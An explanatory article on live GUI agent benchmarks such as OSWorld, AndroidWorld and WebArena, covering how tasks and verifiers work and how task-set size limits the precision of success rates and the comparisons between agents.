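# Small fixed test sets and generalisation claims in GUI agent benchmarks

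## What a GUI benchmark score measures

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, buttons, menus and text fields through which people operate software. A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out written instructions through a GUI. It receives an image of the screen, picks an action such as a click, keystroke or swipe, and repeats this with each new screen until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. GUI agents that operate desktop computers are also called computer-use agents.

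Developers compare GUI agents mostly by their scores on public benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks in working software, with programs that check the results. Most have about 100 to 800 tasks in a handful of applications. The score is a single percentage, which people use to predict how an agent will do on work outside the benchmark. Whether the score supports that prediction depends on what the tasks involve and what the programs check.

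### One task from start to finish

AndroidWorld, a benchmark from Google, runs agents on an emulated Android phone. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in Markor, a note-taking app. The agent has to create a note with a given file name and text, then send the note's whole content by SMS to a given phone number. An instruction that leaves such details blank is a task template. Filling in the blanks, for example with the file name "shopping", the text "milk and rice" and a phone number, turns the template into a task instance. AndroidWorld's software fills the blanks at random from a numbered seed, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same instance.

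Before the agent starts, the software puts the phone into a known state. It runs a virtual Pixel 6 with Android 13 and fixed app versions, sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, and runs the task's own set-up code. The clock is fixed because the meaning of "tomorrow" in a calendar entry, for example, would otherwise depend on when the test was run.

The agent then gets the instruction, a screenshot, and a machine-readable outline of the elements on the screen, which Android provides for accessibility tools. It might open Markor, tap the button for a new file, type the name and the text, save, open the share menu, choose the messaging app, enter the number and press send. No particular route is required, so an agent that retypes the text in the messaging app can do just as well.

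When the agent stops, a verifier, which is a program or judge, decides whether the agent completed the task. For the Markor template, the verifier checks whether a file with the right name and content exists on the phone, and whether the phone's message database holds that text, addressed to that number. It averages the two results, so an agent that writes the note but doesn't send the message gets half a mark. AndroidWorld then runs tear-down code and moves on to the next task. Other verifiers, including those of the original OSWorld benchmark for desktop computers, give only a pass or fail.

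The success rate is the share of test tasks that the verifier marks as completed. In 2024, the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested reached 30.6%, and people reached 80.0%. Both figures are based on the state at the end of each task. Neither of the Markor verifier's two checks would detect wrong turns along the way or the accidental deletion of another note.

### How large the main benchmarks are

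The table covers five live benchmarks, meaning ones in which the agent operates running software and a verifier inspects the outcome.

| Benchmark | Platform | Tasks | Templates | Applications or sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Ubuntu desktop | 369, or 361 without Google Drive | one task each | 9 |
| AndroidWorld | Android phone | 116 per pass, with unlimited instances | 116 | 20 |
| WebArena | Simulated websites | 812 | 241 | 6 |
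| WindowsAgentArena | Windows desktop | 154 | one task each | 11 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop and simulated websites | 108 | one task each | 31 sites, plus desktop applications |

The task counts for OSWorld come from the *OSWorld* page by XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. The lab allows test runs to leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, because network problems often break their set-up. The same page gives WebArena's 812 tasks and 241 templates, or between three and four tasks per template. Rawles and colleagues supply the number of applications for OSWorld and WebArena, and both figures for WindowsAgentArena. The last row comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, which presents a separate and much harder set of tasks rather than a revision of the old ones.

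### Why the sets are small

Android in the Wild, a collection of recorded human demonstrations, has more than 30,000 tasks, far more than live benchmarks have. Tests on recordings usually check whether the agent's next action matches the person's, so an agent loses marks for taking a different correct route. Live benchmarks avoid this problem, but developers have to do extra work for every task they add.

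GUI benchmark tasks depend on a correct starting state. One OSWorld task tells the agent to copy a screenshot to the user's cursor position in a document. To put the cursor there, the set-up script must open LibreOffice Writer, wait for the document to load and press the down key eight times. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), early versions of OSWorld's software could not guarantee that order of events, and the set-up of several tasks failed.

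The verifier takes even more work, because it has to accept every correct result and reject everything else. For example, if the instruction is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, some people would also change the spacing of the empty line between them and others would not, and both results are correct. XLANG Lab wrote 134 checking functions for OSWorld's 369 tasks. It spent over 400 working hours on four rounds of checks before the release in April 2024, but outside users still found about 300 problems, which took about ten people two months to fix. Writing a verifier for a template is harder still, because it has to work correctly however the blanks are filled in.

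Longer tasks take more work to create. A small group of trained annotators produced most of *OSWorld 2.0*. They learned each program from tutorials and manuals, then wrote the task, its files, its set-up and its verifier. A second annotator reviewed every draft. Later, two other people completed each task in full, and several AI agents attempted it so that the team could check the scoring for loopholes. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, and at that rate the two human attempts at each of the 108 tasks come to roughly 350 hours.

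Each test also takes time and money. Every task needs its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the software can reset. A pass through OSWorld used to take more than ten hours, until XLANG Lab spread the work over as many as 50 cloud machines. Model fees are extra. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, runs an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which estimates that one pass with a limit of 300 steps per task costs about $180 for the cheapest agent listed and $2,750 for the most expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement estimates, from a simulation of the model's speed, that it takes roughly 40 minutes per task. At that rate, one machine would need three days to run 108 tasks in a row. Most research groups would be unable to build or run a benchmark of several thousand tasks this difficult.

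### Where the top scores stand

Agents have passed the human score on OSWorld. XLANG Lab measured people at 72.36% in 2024, when the best agent scored 12.24%. The current edition, OSWorld-Verified, contains the repaired tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of 7 August, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first, with 90.2%. That system wraps a model in additional software and can run code as well as click. The highest-scoring model that works through the screen alone is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 86.0%. Both scores come from single runs. According to Steel.dev, which collects AI agent scores, Alibaba reports 86.1% for its Qwen3.8-Max.

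*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems exceed 90% on live Android benchmarks, a group that includes AndroidWorld.

OSWorld 2.0 yields two scores, based on an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The full-completion score is the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts full completion. The two scores can differ widely. If all checkpoints had equal weight, an agent that missed exactly one of 27 in every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero.

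At the benchmark's release in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. Snorkel AI now lists Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.33% full completion and a partial score of 77.67%. (The closest possible completion rate on 108 tasks is 44.44%, or 48 tasks, so this entry probably rests on fewer than 108.) The newest figures, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page in November, are 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These are partial scores on an offline subset of version 2.1, so they are a poor guide to how many tasks the agents finished. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, had a partial score of 77.9% and 41.7% full completion on a modified version of the tasks, according to Steel.dev.

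### Four claims that one score may support

Someone who quotes a success rate can mean quite different things by it. For an agent that passed the Markor task, the possible claims are these:

- The agent can do this task, with this file name, this text and this phone number.
- It can do new instances of the template, with other names, texts and numbers.
- It can do new tasks in the same applications, such as sorting notes into folders or forwarding a message.
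- It can do tasks in new applications, such as a rival note-taking app or a banking app that no benchmark includes.

A score on a fixed test set directly measures only how well an agent performs on the tasks in that set, and only as accurately as the verifiers can judge its performance. The score is also evidence for broader claims, but those claims need further argument.

The claim that a score generalises to new instances of the same tasks needs the least argument, and a benchmark with task templates can test it directly. For example, running AndroidWorld with a new seed gives the agent names and numbers it has not seen before. OSWorld has only one instance of each task, so it can't test this.

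Most public statements about benchmark scores extend the result to new tasks in the same applications. For example, in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), published on 8 December, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and the best scored 98%. The score is direct evidence about those 52 tasks, but the title also covers office work that no agent attempted in the test. The company's staff also reviewed various ways to make the tasks harder and found none that was fair and also separated the best models by their use of the browser. This makes the wider claim more believable, within the range of difficulties the staff thought of.

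Epoch AI's staff read through OSWorld's tasks, judged them representative of what people do on computers, and concluded that an agent scoring near the top of the scale can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux in popular open-source programs. The limits on that conclusion matter. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0, which keeps LibreOffice, Chrome and other programs from the old benchmark. The median task takes a person about two minutes in OSWorld and 1.6 hours in OSWorld 2.0. Some of the drop comes from stricter scoring and additional applications, so it does not measure the effect of length alone. It still shows that a score on short tasks can badly mislead a buyer who needs an agent for long ones.

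The tasks are not a random sample of what people do in these programs, so statistics alone cannot justify generalising from the scores to that wider range of work. OSWorld 2.0's annotators took their ideas from online forums, tutorials and their own work, and the team dropped any task that stayed ambiguous or that no verifier could score reliably. The surviving tasks therefore lean towards work with a checkable result. It is hard to know how much this shifts the scores, or in which direction, because nobody can reliably score the missing tasks.

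A fixed test set gives the weakest support to claims about new applications, because its applications are chosen for practical reasons. AndroidWorld uses only apps that work without a login and can keep their data on the phone, so that the benchmark software can reset them and read the outcome. This excludes most banking, shopping and social media apps. Most benchmarks also test each task in only one app. A high score can then mean that the agent has mastered the task or, as Tran and colleagues point out, only that it knows that app. Adding more tasks in the same app would not show which is true.

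## How the number of tasks limits precision

If XLANG Lab had written 369 other tasks of the same kind, every agent's OSWorld score would be slightly different. Sampling error is the difference between an agent's score on the chosen tasks and its score on all tasks of that kind, due to chance in which tasks were chosen. It can't be measured directly, because nobody can run an agent on every such task. If the tasks were independent random draws, the score and the number of tasks would be enough to calculate the error's typical size. This calculation is the usual starting point, although real benchmark tasks are not random draws, which limits what the result means.

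### The standard error of a success rate

Suppose that an agent has probability p of completing a task drawn at random, and count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is then p. A success lies 1 − p above this average and has probability p, while a failure lies p below it and has probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, comes to

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

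The variances of independent results add up, so the number of successes in n tasks has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives the success rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured success rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Testers don't know the true rate, so they use the measured rate to calculate the standard error. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, so its standard error with 361 tasks is √(0.86 × 0.14/361), or 1.8 percentage points.

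A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within that distance of its centre. For Fable 5, it runs from 82.4% to 89.6%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers use this interval for AI benchmarks and report the standard error and number of questions with every score.

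The official OSWorld-Verified table has a column for the standard deviation. In Yutori's copy, the value for Fable 5 is 0.0 because the model was run only once. The column measures variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, so even a correct figure would leave out sampling error.

The formula applies to tasks that an agent either passes or fails. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial scores, which vary less from task to task than pass-or-fail results with the same average, so the formula gives too wide an interval for them. Computing the variance from the task scores themselves corrects this.

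### Small test sets and extreme scores

The simple interval works badly when there are few tasks or when the score is near 0% or 100%. Artificial Analysis's best agent completed 98% of 52 office tasks, or 51 of them. The simple interval for that score runs from 94.3% to 101.8%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. An agent that completed all 52 would have a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 52 successes don't prove that it never fails.

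*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the normal distribution for large samples. According to the paper, published scores rarely include an estimate of uncertainty, and most of the estimates that do appear rely on the CLT. The researchers picked 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates error by resampling the results, also fell short of 95%.

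They recommend either a Bayesian interval or one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The simple method computes the standard error from the measured rate, which is unreliable when that rate is close to 0% or 100%. Wilson's method computes the standard error for each possible true rate and keeps the rate if the measured score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If an agent completes 51 of 52 tasks, or 98.1%, the standard error at a possible true rate of 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1/52), or 4.2 points. The measured score is 8.1 points higher than 90%, just under 1.96 standard errors, so 90% is barely inside the interval. The full Wilson interval runs from 89.9% to 99.7%.

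Solving for the two end points gives a formula. With p̂ for the measured rate and z = 1.96,

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

The interval's centre is what the score would be with about two extra successes and two extra failures, so it lies nearer to 50% than the score does. The interval can't go below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width even for a perfect score.

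Miller relies on the simple interval for any benchmark with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works when its assumptions hold, but object that nobody can tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that better methods are just as easy to use. The choice makes little difference for a whole GUI benchmark with a middling score. Fable 5's Wilson interval is 82.0% to 89.2%, and each end is less than half a percentage point from that of the simple interval. The choice matters more for scores close to 100%, which are now common on AndroidWorld, and for small groups of tasks within a benchmark.

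The table gives Wilson intervals for several sizes of test set.

| Tasks | Benchmark of this size | Score 20% | Score 50% | Score 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | 11.2–33.0% | 36.6–63.4% | 73.8–93.0% |
| 108 | OSWorld 2.0 | 13.5–28.5% | 40.7–59.3% | 78.2–91.3% |
| 116 | AndroidWorld | 13.7–28.2% | 41.0–59.0% | 78.5–91.2% |
| 361 | OSWorld | 16.2–24.4% | 44.9–55.1% | 82.0–89.2% |
| 812 | WebArena | 17.4–22.9% | 46.6–53.4% | 83.4–88.2% |

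All of these intervals assume independent tasks. Many of WebArena's tasks share a template, so the last row is too optimistic.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% at the release of OSWorld 2.0, or about 22 of 108 tasks. The confidence interval for that score is roughly 14% to 29%. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. In a version of OSWorld 2.0 with 432 tasks, the two human attempts at each task would take about 1,400 hours, and a score of 50% would still be uncertain by nearly five points in each direction.

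Even 108 tasks are enough to detect a large improvement. Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7% on Steel.dev's list corresponds to 45 of 108 tasks. The gap between 22 and 45 tasks is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance in the choice of tasks is a very unlikely explanation. (Part of the gap could come from the modified tasks and grading in that run.)

### Two agents on the same tasks

People mostly use benchmark scores to decide which of two agents is better. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, each in one run. With 361 tasks, these scores have standard errors of 1.8 and 2.0 points. If each agent had done a separate random set of tasks, the variances would add, and the 2.6-point gap would have a standard error of √(1.8² + 2.0²), or about 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the gap would run from −2.6 to +7.8 points, which is compatible with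 Opus 5 being slightly better.

But this calculation ignores the fact that both agents did the same tasks. Some tasks are easy or hard for every agent, so they don't help to tell two agents apart. A paired comparison removes the effect of these differences in difficulty by comparing the agents' results task by task. Miller expects many of the same questions to be hard even for unrelated models, and calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra test runs.

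The standard paired method for pass-or-fail tasks is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947 and which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for such results. It uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

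Fable 5 completed about nine more of the 361 tasks than Opus 5. Many different splits would produce that net gain, and they differ greatly as evidence. The following two are illustrations, not the real counts:

- Fable 5 alone completed 25 tasks and Opus 5 alone completed 16. Of 41 fair coin tosses, a split at least this uneven happens about 21% of the time (p = 0.21), so the evidence that Fable 5 is better is weak.
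- Fable 5 alone completed 12 tasks and Opus 5 alone completed 3. A split at least this uneven happens in only 3.5% of cases (p = 0.035), so the evidence is stronger.

If the two agents' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 94 tasks, and pairing their results by task wouldn't make the comparison more precise. The fewer tasks they disagree on, the stronger the evidence a net gain of nine tasks provides that one agent is better. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from two overall percentages, so they can't tell from a leaderboard that lists only those whether its top two entries really differ. XLANG Lab publishes recordings of verified runs, and where both agents' runs are available, readers can count the tasks that only one of them completed.

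Stanford's AIMS Lab has collected task-by-task results for three agents on the 116 templates of AndroidWorld, the benchmark by Rawles and colleagues. AutoDevice passed 110, DroidRun 106 and FinalRun 89. AutoDevice's four-task lead over DroidRun cannot be statistically significant, whichever tasks each agent passed. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the two agents differed on only four tasks and AutoDevice passed all four, but four tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side 12.5% of the time. If they differed on more tasks, the same lead would be weaker evidence.

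DroidRun solved 17 more tasks than FinalRun, a statistically significant difference regardless of which tasks each agent solved. DroidRun failed ten tasks, so FinalRun can have solved at most ten that DroidRun failed. DroidRun would then have solved 27 that FinalRun failed. Even in this least favourable case, the p-value is about 0.008. The lab also hosts task-by-task results for eight agents on *OSWorld 2.0*, which allow similar comparisons.

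In McNemar's test, a lead of fewer than six tasks is never significant at the 0.05 level, however many tasks the benchmark has. If two agents disagree on five tasks and the same agent succeeds on all five, the p-value is 0.0625, which is the probability that five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. With six tasks, it falls to 0.031. Six tasks are 12 percentage points on a set of 50, 5.6 on OSWorld 2.0 and 1.7 on 361 OSWorld tasks.

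### The smallest gain a benchmark can detect

Even if one agent really is better, a statistical test may fail to show it. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a stated size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a simple case in which a change to an agent fixes 5% of all tasks of a certain kind and breaks none. A set of 60 such tasks would contain three of the fixed ones on average, but McNemar's test requires at least six for a significant result. The chance that the set contains six or more is only 7.9%. The paper calculates that detecting this improvement with 80% power requires 157 tasks. Most improvements also break a few tasks that the agent used to pass, which raises the required number.

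A general formula follows from the standard error. For a significant result, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly that large, sampling error pushes the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If d is the share of tasks on which two agents disagree, the standard error of the gap is close to √(d/n), so

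smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

An unpaired comparison assumes that the agents' successes are unrelated, which makes the rate of disagreement, d, equal to 2p(1 − p). That is about 50% for two agents with success rates near 50%, and about 24% for two agents near 86%. A paired comparison uses the actual rate of disagreement, which is usually lower. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) measured a rate of 14% for the same model running in different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). This figure illustrates the effect of pairing, though the rate could be quite different for two GUI agents.

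The table shows the smallest gain, in percentage points, that a test set of each size can detect with 80% power. The last two columns use McNemar's exact test, which requires slightly larger gains than the formula gives. All figures are approximate.

| Tasks | Unpaired, scores near 50% | Unpaired, scores near 86% | Paired, 14% disagreement | Paired, better agent wins every disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
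| 50 | 28 | 19 | none | 15 |
| 108 | 19 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| 116 | 18 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| 361 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 812 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If two agents get different results on 14% of tasks, they will differ on seven of 50 tasks on average. Even if one agent won all of these, it would often have fewer than the six wins needed for a significant result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that at this rate of disagreement, no gain, however large, can be detected with 80% power using fewer than 55 tasks.

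The 2.6-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is only just above the most favourable figure for 361 tasks. If the two models disagree on 14% of tasks, detecting that gap reliably would take about 1,700 tasks, or about 3,000 in an unpaired comparison. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8's launch score was 7.6 points above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 13.0%. That gap is also too small to detect reliably with 108 tasks at the same rate of disagreement. The paper's statement that GPT-5.5 "plateaus" near 13% while Claude models climb higher may well be true, but the overall scores are weak evidence for it.

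Miller used the same kind of calculation to recommend that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. In the worked example behind that figure, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions. The example assumes that testers can measure a model's exact probability of answering each question correctly, which is possible for some multiple-choice tests. A GUI agent either passes or fails a task in a given run, and the result can depend on luck. Accounting for that randomness, with values Miller uses elsewhere in the paper, quadruples the requirement to about 3,900 tasks. Every benchmark in the earlier table of live GUI benchmarks has fewer than a quarter of that many.

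Results from other agent benchmarks suggest that 14% disagreement is somewhat optimistic. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) analysed 262 runs on seven benchmarks for coding and tool-using agents, with 33 to 307 tasks each. They simulated the power of McNemar's test using the disagreements they observed. The smallest reliably detectable gap was 20.7 points on a set of 48 software repairs, 30.2 points on a set of 50 airline customer service requests, and 6.6 points on a set of 307 programming problems. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests AI models on 84 programming tasks in a game engine, reports a detectable gap of 9.2 points for the median pair of models, with each model attempting every task 16 times.

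Gaps too small to detect are common in published results. Srinivasan and Menzies ranked the runs on each benchmark by cost and kept only those that scored higher than every cheaper run. This gave 35 steps from one run to the next more expensive one. In 27 of them, the results were not enough to establish that the more expensive run was better. On the software repair set, the top run cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points more than one that cost $34.16, but the difference was not significant. On the 33-task benchmark, the best and worst of the 32 runs were 15.2 points apart, which is less than six tasks (18.2 points).

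Comparing many pairs of runs on a leaderboard also produces false positives. The 34 software repair runs form 561 pairs. If all 34 were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 28 pairs would seem to differ. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore used a stricter threshold that depends on how many pairs they test, which makes small gaps even harder to confirm.

Two agents can differ in ability even when a test finds no significant difference between them. On the software repair set, the 90% interval for the difference stayed within ten points of zero for only 4.8% of pairs. For almost all the others, the test could not rule out a difference large enough to matter to a buyer. The same is true of Fable 5 and Opus 5, whose unpaired result is compatible with a gap of either zero or five points.

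### Scores for single applications

Developers often split a score by application to find an agent's weak points. OSWorld has 15 tasks for Thunderbird, an email program, and 17 for VLC, a media player. A single task changes the Thunderbird score by 6.7 percentage points and the VLC score by 5.9. An agent that completes 13 of the 15 Thunderbird tasks scores 87%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 62% to 96%. An agent that completes 15 of the 17 VLC tasks scores 88%, with an interval from 66% to 97%.

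Chance alone can make an agent appear to have a speciality or a weakness. If an agent's true success rate were 86% in every application, it would get a perfect score on 15 Thunderbird tasks about one time in ten, and would complete 11 or fewer (73% at best) about one time in seven. With nine applications and dozens of agents, a results table will contain several such scores. The highest and lowest scores in the table will tend to be the ones that chance affected most.

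Comparing agents is even harder. The minimum lead of six tasks equals 40 percentage points on a set of 15 tasks and about 35 on a set of 17. If one agent completes 13 Thunderbird tasks, the difference can be statistically significant only if the other completes seven or fewer.

*OSWorld 2.0* groups its tasks by type of difficulty, and some groups are small. Ten tasks change while the agent is working, and six require it to ask the user for missing information. On those six, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%. The paper presents this as the clearest sign that Opus 4.7 is better at judging when to ask. But over six tasks, the 8.9-point gap equals about half the credit for one task, so a few checkpoints in one task could account for it. If an agent completed none of the six in full, the Wilson interval for its completion rate would still extend to 39%.

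Pooling similar applications, such as the three LibreOffice programs in OSWorld, gives narrower confidence intervals but no longer shows which program lowers the score. For a claim about a single application, it is better to write more tasks for it. An 86% score on 100 Thunderbird tasks would have an interval about 14 points wide, compared with 34 points for a score of 13 out of 15.

### When the tasks are not a random sample

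All of these intervals assume that the tasks are random draws from a larger population. Critics can fairly object that they aren't, because no list of all desktop tasks exists to draw from and developers keep only the tasks they can score reliably. Whether the objection matters depends on what someone claims from the score.

A claim about these exact tasks has no error from task sampling. Fable 5 completed about nine more OSWorld-Verified tasks than Opus 5 in the recorded runs, and stating that requires no interval. A repeat of the test would use the same tasks, so only run-to-run variation would add uncertainty. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats performance on a fixed set of tasks as a separate quantity to estimate, and describes it as the right one for reporting performance on a published benchmark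 or comparing two models on the same problems. An interval designed for a wider population of tasks is wider than necessary for this quantity. In Miller's example of questions with evenly spread difficulty, a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions, and leaving it out would make the interval about 18% narrower.

Most readers want to know how an agent will do on tasks other than the particular 361 it was tested on, and Miller defends the usual intervals for that purpose. Miller treats the questions as if they were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population", so that the score estimates an underlying skill. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing such intervals, likewise describes a score as a noisy estimate of "an underlying population quantity".

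Treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample is easiest to defend if the population is defined narrowly, such as all the tasks that the same annotators might have written under the same rules. The benchmark's tasks are plausibly close to a random sample of that population, except that some related tasks resemble each other. The interval then gives a reasonable estimate of how much the score would change if the same team wrote a new set of tasks.

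The interval of 82.0% to 89.2% does not measure how well the agent would do on a company's own work. The annotators may have chosen tasks that are easier or harder than that work, and the interval does not account for this bias. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of real desktop tasks have results that no verifier can check, and that Fable 5 succeeds at 60% of those and 86% of the rest. Its success rate on all desktop tasks would be 78%, well below the interval. With ten times as many checkable tasks, the interval would shrink to about 85% to 87%, and its lower end would be even further from the true rate.

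For a claim about a wider range of work, the interval shows only the minimum uncertainty. A gap that could easily be due to chance in the choice of tasks is weak evidence that one agent is generally better, and possible bias makes it weaker. Bias could also explain a gap that is too large to be due to chance. For example, one agent might be better at producing files that a verifier can check, and another at page layouts that only a person can judge. A benchmark without layout tasks would favour the first agent, and McNemar's test could give a very small p-value even if the second agent were the better choice for an office that mostly designs brochures.

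## Repeated runs, shared templates and shared applications

The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) assumes that the results on n tasks are independent, but in GUI benchmarks they often aren't. Several WebArena tasks come from the same template, dozens of OSWorld tasks use the same program, and repeated runs reuse the same tasks. Results within such a group tend to be similar, so another result from the group adds less information than one from an unrelated task.

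### Four sources of variance

Suppose that testers build a benchmark in steps. They pick A applications at random from all the software they care about and write T templates for each. They fill in the blanks of each template I times, and the agent attempts each of the resulting task instances R times. Chance affects the score at every step, and the variances add up:

variance of the score = V_app/A + V_template/(A × T) + V_instance/(A × T × I) + V_run/(A × T × I × R)

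- V_app is the variance of the agent's true success rate from one application to another.
- V_template is the variance between templates within an application. For example, the agent may be good at creating notes and bad at sorting them.
- V_instance is the variance between instances of a template, such as a note with a short text and one with a long text.
- V_run is the variance between attempts at the same instance.

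For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the four variance components add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. The denominators are the total numbers of applications, templates, instances and attempts in the test, in that order. More runs therefore shrink only the last term, while new instances shrink the last two, new templates the last three, and new applications all four. Even with unlimited tasks in the same applications, V_app/A remains.

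How many of the terms count as error depends on what someone wants to claim from the score.

| Claim | Sources of error |
|---|---|
| The agent would score the same on these tasks again | Runs |
| It can do new instances of these templates | Instances and runs |
| It can do new tasks in these applications | Templates, instances and runs |
| It can do tasks in new applications | Applications, templates, instances and runs |

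The formula also applies to a paired comparison of two agents. Each V then measures how much the gap between them varies, so an application that suits only one of them still adds error.

### Run-to-run variation

Language models usually pick each piece of text at random from a weighted list of options, so an agent can act differently each time it attempts a task. In the largest study of this effect, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, not GUI agents, on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

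Half of the runs used a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The scores still varied, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token is most likely. Two of these runs on the same bug began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

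GUI agents have further sources of variation, such as pages that load at different speeds, but testers rarely measure the effect. Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results has 110 entries, of which 94 are based on one run each, including the top seven. The other 16 are based on two to ten runs each, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.2 points. Many of these standard deviations are very rough estimates. For example, the 2.2 points for Holo3-35B-A3B, the highest-ranked agent with more than one run, is calculated from two scores about three points apart.

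The entry with the most runs is Agent S3 with GPT-5, which averaged 62.6% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Ten runs are enough to estimate how much of the error comes from variation between runs. With 361 tasks, V_run is about 0.015² × 361, or 0.08. The total variance of one attempt is 0.626 × 0.374, or 0.23, so variation between runs accounts for about a third of the variance and differences between tasks account for the rest. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is 2.5 points with one run and 2.1 with ten, and unlimited runs would barely lower it further. Ten runs use 3,610 attempts, and making each attempt on a different task would lower the standard error to 0.8 points.

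Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the same split in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, using GAIA and FRAMES, two sets of questions that require research and reasoning. They ran most agents 64 times on each question. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it answered 6.6% correctly. Agent S3's value on OSWorld is about 0.65 by the estimate above.

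This correlation limits how much repeated runs can improve precision. Unlimited runs on a set of tasks give the same precision as a single run on 1/correlation times as many tasks. That is about 1.5 times as many tasks at a correlation of 0.65, and about 3.3 times as many at 0.30.

Mustahsan and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of attempts between tasks and repeated runs. The run term depends only on the total number of attempts, while the task term shrinks with every new task. It is therefore best to attempt as many tasks as possible once each, and to repeat tasks only when there are no new ones left. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, and there are 400 attempts. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks. By the same formula, one run on each of 400 tasks would nearly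 halve the standard error of the 100-task design.

Repeated runs are easy to miscount as new tasks. One formula in the paper divides the variance by the total number of attempts. For GPT-5, which scored 77.3% over 64 runs on 50 FRAMES questions, this would give a standard error of 0.7 points. The confidence intervals in the paper's results use the 50 question averages instead, and imply a standard error of about 4.2 points.

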